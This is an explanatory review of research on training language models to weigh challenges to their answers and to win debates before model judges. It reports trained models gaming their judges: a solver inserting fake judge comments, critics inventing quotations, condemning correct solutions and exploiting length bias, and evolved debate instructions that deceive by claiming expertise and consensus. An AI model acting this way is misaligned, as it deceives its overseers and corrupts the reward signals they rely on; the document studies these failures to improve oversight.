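With Self-Disagreement, the final answers are only 0.3 points better than the first ones on Qwen and 0.9 points better on Gemma. A model that ignored its own objections would have done almost as well. These averages therefore show that the training stopped models from dropping right answers because of their own objections, but they give little evidence of whether the models could recognise a good objection.

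Abbasloo and Cheng also tested two variants of the method, only on Qwen, that changed the source of the challenge. In one, every challenge was the same passage, a complaint that the solution was "not framed rigorously" with a call to reconsider. Training with it raised the score after challenge by 2.70 points, compared with 5.90 for the full method. Practice at being contradicted may therefore account for nearly half the gain. The rest could come from reading real arguments or from sometimes having to accept one, since the fixed passage contains no answer that could be right.

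In the other variant, the challenges came from Qwen3-14B, a larger model. The gain was 5.09 points, so the outside opponent's challenges worked no better than the model's own, and they required extra hardware throughout training. But Qwen3-14B is less than twice the size of the model it was challenging, and a much stronger opponent might produce a larger gain.

The verdict matters as well. In a smaller comparison on Qwen, the original model gave up a right answer in 10.3% of all cases. The rate fell to 2.9% when training required a verdict but didn't reward it, and to 1.0% with the full reward.

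### Discrimination and firmness

Abbasloo and Cheng claim that their models learned to tell correct challenges from incorrect ones. But both models also became much firmer, meaning more reluctant to change their answers in general. On the 327 questions, Qwen's rate of correct holding rose from 53.3% to 88.9%, but its rate of correct yielding fell from 84.1% to 53.3%. Gemma's rate of correct holding rose from 25.1% to 89.5%, while its rate of correct yielding fell from 93.2% to 55.4%. Each model now fails to benefit from almost half of the correct challenges to its wrong answers.

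Overall accuracy still rose because holding was the right choice more often than yielding. For the trained Qwen, only the model was right in 41.2% of cases, and only the challenger was right in 13.0%. A gain in holding therefore counted about three times as much as an equal loss in yielding.

Abbasloo and Cheng divide the overall gain into a part from better first answers and a part from better handling of each situation, which they call skill. Skill accounts for 11.08 of the 12.3 points on Qwen, but a model can also raise its skill figure by never changing its answers. If the trained Qwen had kept all its first answers, it would have scored 72.9%, compared with 64.8% if it had handled challenges as the original model did. Such firmness alone would therefore count as about 8 points of skill. The same calculation gives about 6 points for Gemma, whose actual skill figure was 14.83, so firmness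 can explain less of Gemma's gain.

The odds ratio is a better measure. Let *h* be the rate of correct holding and *y* the rate of correct yielding. The ratio is

[*h*/(1 − *h*)] × [*y*/(1 − *y*)].

If a model switches equally often whether the challenge is right or wrong, then *y* = 1 − *h* and the ratio is 1, however often it switches. Qwen's ratio rose from 6.0 to 9.1 after training, and Gemma's rose from 4.6 to 10.6.

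These figures can be used to roughly separate the effects of firmness and discrimination. If Qwen had become just as firm with no change in its odds ratio, its rate of correct yielding would have fallen to 43%, but the actual rate was 53%. For Gemma, the same calculation gives 35%, and the actual rate was 55%. Qwen's behaviour therefore changed mostly because it became firmer, with a smaller gain in discrimination, while Gemma's discrimination improved more.

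This comparison is still flawed because each model was defending its own first answers, and some models may have had easier cases. In an appendix, Abbasloo and Cheng remove this difference by giving every model the original model's first answer and the same challenge to it. They also test whether an instruction alone could make the original model firmer. The odds ratios here are converted from the logarithms they report.

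| Model | Correct holding | Correct yielding | Average of the two | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 53.4% | 84.0% | 68.7% | 6.0 |
| Qwen, told to change only if proved wrong beyond doubt | 59.5% | 81.1% | 70.3% | not reported |
| Qwen, accuracy-only training | 51.7% | 85.1% | 68.4% | 6.1 |
| Qwen, verdict required but not rewarded | 83.2% | 65.9% | 74.6% | 9.7 |
| Qwen, stubbornness penalty of 2 | 84.1% | 64.8% | 74.5% | 9.9 |
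| Qwen, Self-Disagreement | 89.4% | 58.3% | 73.8% | 11.8 |
| Gemma, original | 24.8% | 93.2% | 59.0% | 4.5 |
| Gemma, Self-Disagreement | 89.4% | 63.0% | 76.2% | 15.3 |

Discrimination still improved under this stricter test. The average of the two rates rose by 5.1 points for Qwen (95% interval 2.4 to 7.7) and by 17.2 points for Gemma. The three versions of Qwen trained on real challenges have about the same average and differ mainly in firmness. A developer can therefore adjust the reward to set how firm a model is.

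Whether the trained or the original model does better depends on who argues with it. Based on the rates in the table, the trained Qwen does better as long as the challenger is right in less than 58% of the cases where exactly one of them is right. Above that, the original does better because it defers more. For Gemma the threshold is 68%. The effect shows up against GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the 17 challengers, where the original Gemma ended on the right answer 76.3% of the time and the trained one 72.3%.

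Abbasloo and Cheng also tried to match the models' firmness, using the nine benchmarks and challenges from Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. They adjusted the original model's output probabilities in favour of its first answer until it switched as rarely as the trained one. On Gemma, the trained model's average of holding and yielding was still 10.4 points higher with Gemini's challenges and 7.0 points higher with Claude's. On Qwen the differences were 17.7 and 9.9 points, although the adjustments planned in advance were too weak and the researchers had to add stronger ones. The result rules out the simplest explanation, that any model that switched less would do as well, but forcing the final answer is a crude method, and a model that had learned to be firm might choose better which answers to keep.

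The results with Gemini are more direct evidence that the trained Qwen had some success in choosing when to keep its answer and when to yield. About 53% of Qwen's first answers on the benchmarks were right. Gemini, which was instructed to object even to right answers, was right on 36.2% of the questions. After reading Gemini's challenges, the trained Qwen was right 66.4% of the time and the original 52.3%. The trained model would have scored well below 66.4% if it had kept every first answer or accepted every challenge.

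Persuasion-balanced training did less well on the same kind of test. Abbasloo and Cheng gave the same multi-step problems and outside challenges to the released version of Llama-3.1-8B that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had trained on trivia. The training had raised the model's rate of correct holding from 23.6% to 38.7% but lowered its rate of correct yielding from 84.2% to 69.5%, so the average of the two barely changed, from 53.9% to 54.1%. On these harder problems, the trained model was firmer but no better at telling when to hold and when to yield. A Llama trained by Self-Disagreement averaged 59.8%, but it had trained on questions more like those in the test, so this doesn't show that the method itself is better.

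A model can make the right decision for bad reasons, and the reward doesn't check the reasons. Abbasloo and Cheng had three AI judges read the replies without the answer key. In 350 cases where both the original and the trained model had kept a right answer, the judges found that the original failed to reason genuinely about the challenge 20.2% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the trained model. Abbasloo and Cheng caution that a good score doesn't prove the reasoning is sound.

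### How far the skill carried over

The evidence of transfer is stronger for Self-Disagreement than for the earlier methods, at least on questions with known answers. Qwen's accuracy after being challenged improved on all nine new benchmarks, including murder mysteries (from 58.5% to 61.3%) and a difficult mathematics competition (from 17.5% to 25.4%). But most of these benchmarks had new questions in subjects the training data already covered, such as competition mathematics, science and code.

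The skill also carried over to new opponents. The original Qwen's accuracy varied by 26.5 points depending on which of the 17 challengers it faced, while the trained model's varied by 11.1. The trained model also accepted challengers' answers at rates roughly in line with how often they were right. It accepted 62.0% of answers on a set of questions where the challenger was right 60.4% of the time, and 41.8% in training, where the challenger was right 39.5% of the time. Individual verdicts could still be wrong, but the change in acceptance rate shows that the model had learned more than a fixed level of suspicion.

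Training used only one round of challenge, but the models also improved on tests with three. Qwen answered correctly after every round on 70.0% of the questions, up from 50.2% before training, and Gemma did so on 48.1%, up from 6.5%.

Abbasloo and Cheng applied the method to four more models, and accuracy under challenge rose in all of them.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
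| Gemma 3 12B | 53.0% | 68.1% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 40.5% | 46.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.4% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 71.1% | 73.4% |

This shows that the method works on other model families, not that a trained model can apply its skill to something new. Qwen3 14B, which rarely capitulated to begin with, gained the least. Abbasloo and Cheng had predicted this, and larger models that already handle challenges well may also gain little.

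All the challengers were language models. The main tests kept the training format, which includes a request for a verdict, and a person in an ordinary conversation wouldn't make that request.

Because the reward depends on an answer key, the method can't be used as it stands on contested questions. Expert ratings of arguments might replace the key, but Abbasloo and Cheng did not test this. They also didn't measure whether the firmness their models learned on checkable problems also appears in moral and political arguments, where it could make a model dogmatic.

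## Training models to win debates before a judge

Debate training uses a judge instead of the answer key that Self-Disagreement needs. Models play a debate game many thousands of times, based on a 2018 proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei.

1. A solver answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A critic reads the solution and attacks it.
3. A judge, usually a weaker model that does not change during training, reads both and decides whether the answer is right.
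4. If the judge accepts the answer, the solver gets the reward. If not, the critic gets it. Reinforcement learning then makes the winning messages more probable.

The same model usually plays both solver and critic under different instructions, so its opponent improves as it does.

DEBATE and DEBATUNE trained models on conversations completed before training began. In this game, the models write new exchanges throughout training, so the supply of examples is unlimited. The only label is the judge's opinion, so no one needs to know the right answers. But if a critic persuades the judge that 18 − 12 is 7, training rewards the critic. If the judge makes the same mistake regularly, the models can learn to exploit it, which is a form of reward hacking.

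### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

The early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In 2023, Michael and colleagues had people debate questions from QuALITY, a reading test based on short stories. Two debaters read the story and argued for different answers, while the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% in an arrangement called consultancy, where a single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time.

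Later experiments used language models as debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, debates helped model judges reach 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% for simple baselines. The researchers made the debaters more persuasive by selecting among their outputs, without training them, and this helped the judges.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a language model to win debates before a judge. They first fine-tuned a small Llama model on debates by people and by GPT-4. The model then debated copies of itself, writing two alternative speeches at each turn. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, rated its confidence in each side at the end of the debate. The researchers trained the model to prefer the speech that led to more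 confidence in its side.

Unlike ordinary preference training, this method also used the size of the difference between the speeches. If the two speeches led to average confidence *r*₁ and *r*₂, the model learned to prefer the first with probability

1/(1 + e^(−7(*r*₁ − *r*₂))).

If one speech left the judge 70% confident and the other 60%, the target was about 67%, so a slightly better speech had only a slight effect.

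After training on 1,252 questions, the model won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31%. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, even though the model was not rewarded for helping the judge find the truth. A model trained the same way to persuade the judge without an opponent also became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate.

The researchers also compared what the judge read. The figures average over all stages of training.

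| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One model arguing for one answer | 68% |
| Arguments for both answers, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Arguments for both answers together, with neither side replying | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the benefit came from seeing the case for both answers. Debates with a single round, in which nobody could reply, were as useful to the judge as debates with two. The trained debaters mainly learned to quote more, and their speeches contained 96% more quoted words than before training. Quotations would help less if the judge could already read the story.

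The test used 433 new questions, and the researchers removed any that shared a story with the debates used for fine-tuning. The skill therefore carried over to new stories, but the task was the same. It also carried over to a new judge. Across versions of the debater, win rates with an untrained GPT-4o as judge had a correlation of 0.98 with those under the original judge. For models trained without an opponent, the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned to appeal to the original judge in particular.

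### Mathematics with a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) let the judge see the whole problem. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model provides the reward. The researchers used a private set of problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult high-school contest. In the debate runs, they used the known answers only to measure the results.

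A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class served as both solver and critic, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite served as judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The solver started slightly below that level but soon exceeded it.

The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts that accepted its answer, and the critic's was the remaining share. Both could reason privately before writing, but the critic lost reward if its visible message exceeded the run's limit of 50, 100 or 150 words.

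Kenton and colleagues compared this with training on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and with training on the true answers.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between using the judge alone and using the true answers. The two-point difference is small, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty because they treat repeated attempts at one problem as independent.

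The critic made a larger difference after accuracy peaked. The solver trained without a critic kept earning more reward as its accuracy fell, while the one trained with a critic stayed close to its peak accuracy for the rest of training. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so a method that remains stable is more useful than one that briefly does well.

The judge's reliability followed the same pattern. Kenton and colleagues measured it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Let *a* be the number of right answers the judge accepts, *b* the wrong answers it accepts, *c* the right answers it rejects and *d* the wrong answers it rejects. The coefficient is

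(*ad* − *bc*)/√((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*d* + *b*)(*d* + *c*)).

Suppose a solver gets 70 of 100 problems right, and the judge accepts 60 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.52. If the solver then learns to sound more convincing, the judge might accept 68 right answers and 27 wrong ones. The solver's average reward rises from 0.70 to 0.95 although it solves no more problems, and the coefficient falls to 0.15. The judge's accuracy would show little of this decline, since it would fall only from 80% to 71%.

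In the real experiment, the coefficient fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one. The solver without a critic had learned to insert fake comments from the judge or an opponent, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Solvers that faced a critic did not learn to insert fake comments, though they still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

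Kenton and colleagues randomly split their problems into a training half and a test half, so every test problem came from the same source as the training problems. The result is therefore not evidence about new topics. They say the most important open question is whether the benefits extend to tasks without checkable answers.

### Critics that exploit the judge

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without word limits, its messages grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased toward longer messages. Kenton and colleagues think training on debate will normally lead to this kind of exploitation unless developers restrict the players. Word limits prevented it, but they also stopped the critic from explaining subtle errors fully.

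Long arguments can mislead the debaters as well. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) describes a math problem on which more copies of a model moved to the wrong answer after a debate. That answer had come with longer reasoning.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic learned to bluff by inventing quotations from the solution, falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and writing in bold and capitals. The judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply to the critic made this judge more reliable and nearly restored the accuracy achieved with the normal judge, although the solver's replies also contained capitals and accusations. A reply gave no advantage with the normal judge.

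Wells and colleagues (2026), whose concurrent study Kenton and colleagues discuss, found a clearer case of exploitation. Their critic learned to condemn every solution in strong language, for instance insisting that it fell short of a complete proof. When the critic could write twice, it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in its last message, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

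| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Solver and critic | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or a copy of the debaters' original model |
| Problems | Unpublished contest-style problems, on which the solver had much to learn | Harder problems from MATH, a public set that the solver had almost mastered |
| Limit on the critic | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens per message, or over 500 words |
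| Solver's accuracy | Rose, then stayed near its peak | Rose |
| Judge's reliability | Stable for most of training | Fell |

Kenton and colleagues suggest that the easier problems led Wells and colleagues to weaken their model by limiting how long it could reason. Message length may also have mattered, given what happened when Kenton and colleagues removed their own limits on it. Giving the critic the last word can't be the whole explanation, since Kenton and colleagues did the same in their main experiment. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference was decisive, and Wells and colleagues reported only one run of each version.

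The solver improved even though the judge got worse, which can happen if the judge still accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose the critic has made the judge so strict that it accepts only 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Right answers still earn four times as much reward on average, so training still favours them. A judge that accepted everything would reward right and wrong answers equally, so training would not favour right ones. The test problems again came from the same collection as the training problems.

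According to Kenton and colleagues, the critic also needs to keep up with the solver. In their preliminary runs, a fixed critic did no better than having none. They also cite contrary evidence from Gould and colleagues (2026), who found that adding a critic improved accuracy but optimising it added little. However, Gould and colleagues selected the best of many outputs instead of training the model.

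### When a critic helps the judge

A critic is useful only if it knows something the judge doesn't and the judge uses that information well. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this without training any models. They measured how well a weaker judge could label a stronger model's answers as right or wrong, since those labels could later serve as rewards. The critic was free to agree with the solver. In the comparison condition, the solver defended its answer without a critic.

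The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model has to infer a rule from a few examples. The table shows how many points the critic added to the judge's macro-F1 score for labelling answers as right or wrong.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
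| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes could easily be due to chance, and the first fell to 7.3 with a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without checking it. The weakened judge in the DeepMind experiment may have had the same problem when it believed invented quotations.

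Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Accepting a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one, because it rewards bad reasoning rather than only withholding a reward. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further replies made no measurable difference.

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. In a post revised in June, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky and colleagues add mathematics problems and say that debate helps once the judge is capable enough. The paper had found that the judge's raw ability did not predict which pairs would benefit. Both explanations could be partly right, since a judge needs some ability to check an objection. Neither explanation covers what happens once training gives the critic a reason to mislead, because the critics studied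 had no such training.

### Does learning to persuade generalise better?

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, claim that models generalise better when optimised to persuade than when optimised to be right. Their experiment evolved the instructions given to debaters and did not train the model, whose weights stayed fixed.

The experiment began with 35 short instructions in seven families, such as logic, flattery and deception. Debaters following these instructions argued over QuALITY questions. After each of 20 rounds, the worst half of the instructions was discarded and a model wrote variations on the rest. One version kept instructions that won debates, while the other kept pairs of instructions that together led the judge to the right answer.

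The researchers then compared the judge's accuracy on the questions used for selection with its accuracy on new ones. The table shows the gap in percentage points. A positive number means the judge did worse on new questions.

| Size of the Qwen2.5 model | 3 questions, persuasion | 3 questions, truth | 100 questions, persuasion | 100 questions, truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | −2.3 | 11.7 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
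| 32 billion | 1.5 | 3.3 | −0.3 | −1.9 |
| 72 billion | −7.1 | 2.6 | −0.4 | 2.8 |

The headline result, a gap 13.94 points smaller, comes from the smallest model, with three questions used for selection and three for testing. With 100 questions, the differences ranged from 0.6 to 3.2 points, and one of them favoured truth. The confidence intervals account for variation among the 15 best sets of instructions but not for the choice of questions, which has a large effect when there are only three.

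The design of the comparison also favours persuasion. Instructions chosen because they gave right answers to three questions will usually score lower on new questions, because their score on those three was partly luck. Choosing instructions for persuasiveness doesn't depend on whether the answers are right, so it has less of this effect. A small gap between the scores on the original and new questions therefore doesn't show that a model has learned better reasoning. The test questions came from different stories but the same reading test.

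Kenton and colleagues found something similar with real training but interpreted it less favourably. When they used a fifth of their problems for training, the model trained on true answers did much worse on new problems than on the training problems. The gap in reward was smaller for a model trained on the judge's verdicts without a critic. They attribute this to the judge having much the same weaknesses on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. Learning to fool the judge may therefore carry over to new problems more easily than learning to solve them.

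Competition doesn't always help, even within one field. *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?* (2026) compared a legal model with a competitive element to a control. In blind comparisons, the competitive version won 28 times, lost 29 and tied nine. A pilot with a stronger adversary split evenly, 32 to 32. An apparent gain of 29% on 18 cases became a slight loss when the sample grew to 29 cases.

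### People as judges

All the training experiments used model judges, because the game requires far more verdicts than people could supply. In the DeepMind experiment, each solution needed eight verdicts. A developer who wants human judgement would have to train a model to imitate it, as Arnesen and colleagues did, or use people only for occasional checks.

Replacing human judges with models matters because the two can respond to debates differently, as they did in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The study used 100 pairs of true and false claims. Its five experiments had 507 human judges in total, about half of whom started with a false view of the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with no debate training.

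Human judges chose the true claim 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it, a little above the 50% expected from guessing. A single adviser did not help them. When the researchers used AI models as judges and did not give them a false belief to start from, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. People gained more than either model, but the models were still much more accurate. That comparison is unfair to the people, many of whom had started with a false belief.

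The researchers also tested whether the benefit of reading a debate transferred to other claims on the same topic. Some people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about another. For example, after a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, they had to say whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The researchers say that the benefit transferred, but the *p*-value was 1.0, so the data give no real evidence that it did.

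Combining several people's verdicts in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. No method of combining model judges' verdicts produced a significant gain. In panels of identical models, a lone dissenting judge was more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one, even when the judge with the right answer had been more confident. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

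An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), was more favourable to model judges. Debate made people 10% more accurate overall than a single adviser did, and models imitating people with particular beliefs did better still. So the evidence doesn't show that model judges are always worse, but a developer can't assume that a debate that helps a person will also help the model that replaces them during training.

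### Are the winning transcripts worth learning from?

If an assistant were trained to copy the winners' messages from the DeepMind experiment, the solutions might be useful examples, since the solver became more accurate and had to write for a reader who would hear objections. The critiques, however, would teach bad habits. In most runs, the critic was told to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But it received more reward when the judge rejected the solution, whether or not the solution was right, and by the end it rarely conceded. It found some real gaps, but it also quibbled over matters such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

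The solver doesn't learn to concede either. In the version with a reply, its instructions were to argue against the critique as hard as it could, and the judge still ruled on its original answer, so admitting an error would only have lost it reward. The game therefore gives models practice in attacking and defending answers, but not in changing their minds. Kenton and colleagues measured accuracy on mathematics and left effects on sycophancy for future work, so we don't know whether their solver would respond better to an ordinary user's objection.

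A published debate from Arnesen and colleagues shows how little a reply can contain. The debaters disagree about why a family in a science-fiction story is travelling. One says they are missionaries who want to colonise planets and quotes a character who expects to have "a good-sized community built up". The other says they want money and quotes the grandfather's complaint about relatives waiting to inherit his fortune. In the second round, each begins by saying that the other has misinterpreted the character's words. Neither quotation settles the question, and neither debater says what evidence would, which they would need to do to find a crux.

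Instructions that win debates can be deceptive. In one run of the experiment by Reedi and colleagues, logic led for most of the rounds, but deception overtook it in the last two. The successful deceptive instructions told debaters to present themselves as leading experts and to emphasise a widespread consensus, whatever the question. Such arguments would not help an onlooker tell which answer was right.

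Better rules might help, but a sound theory isn't enough to align incentives. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models on a version of debate from the theoretical literature, using long reading tasks with checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions and still report misaligned incentives.

If the builder has an answer key, some of the critiques are worth saving. A program can keep the cases in which the solver was wrong and the critic objected, and a reader can then check that the objection identifies the real mistake. Cases in which the solver was right and the critic agreed are also worth saving, and most of them will come from early in training.

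The answer key could also change what the critic learns. Kenton and colleagues tested this with a fixed solver. When they rewarded the critic for correctly labelling solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so reasonably well on new problems. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to give a clear training signal, or the judge may have changed its first verdict too rarely. A critic can correctly label a solution as wrong and still struggle to convince the judge, and training the critic alone may not fix that.
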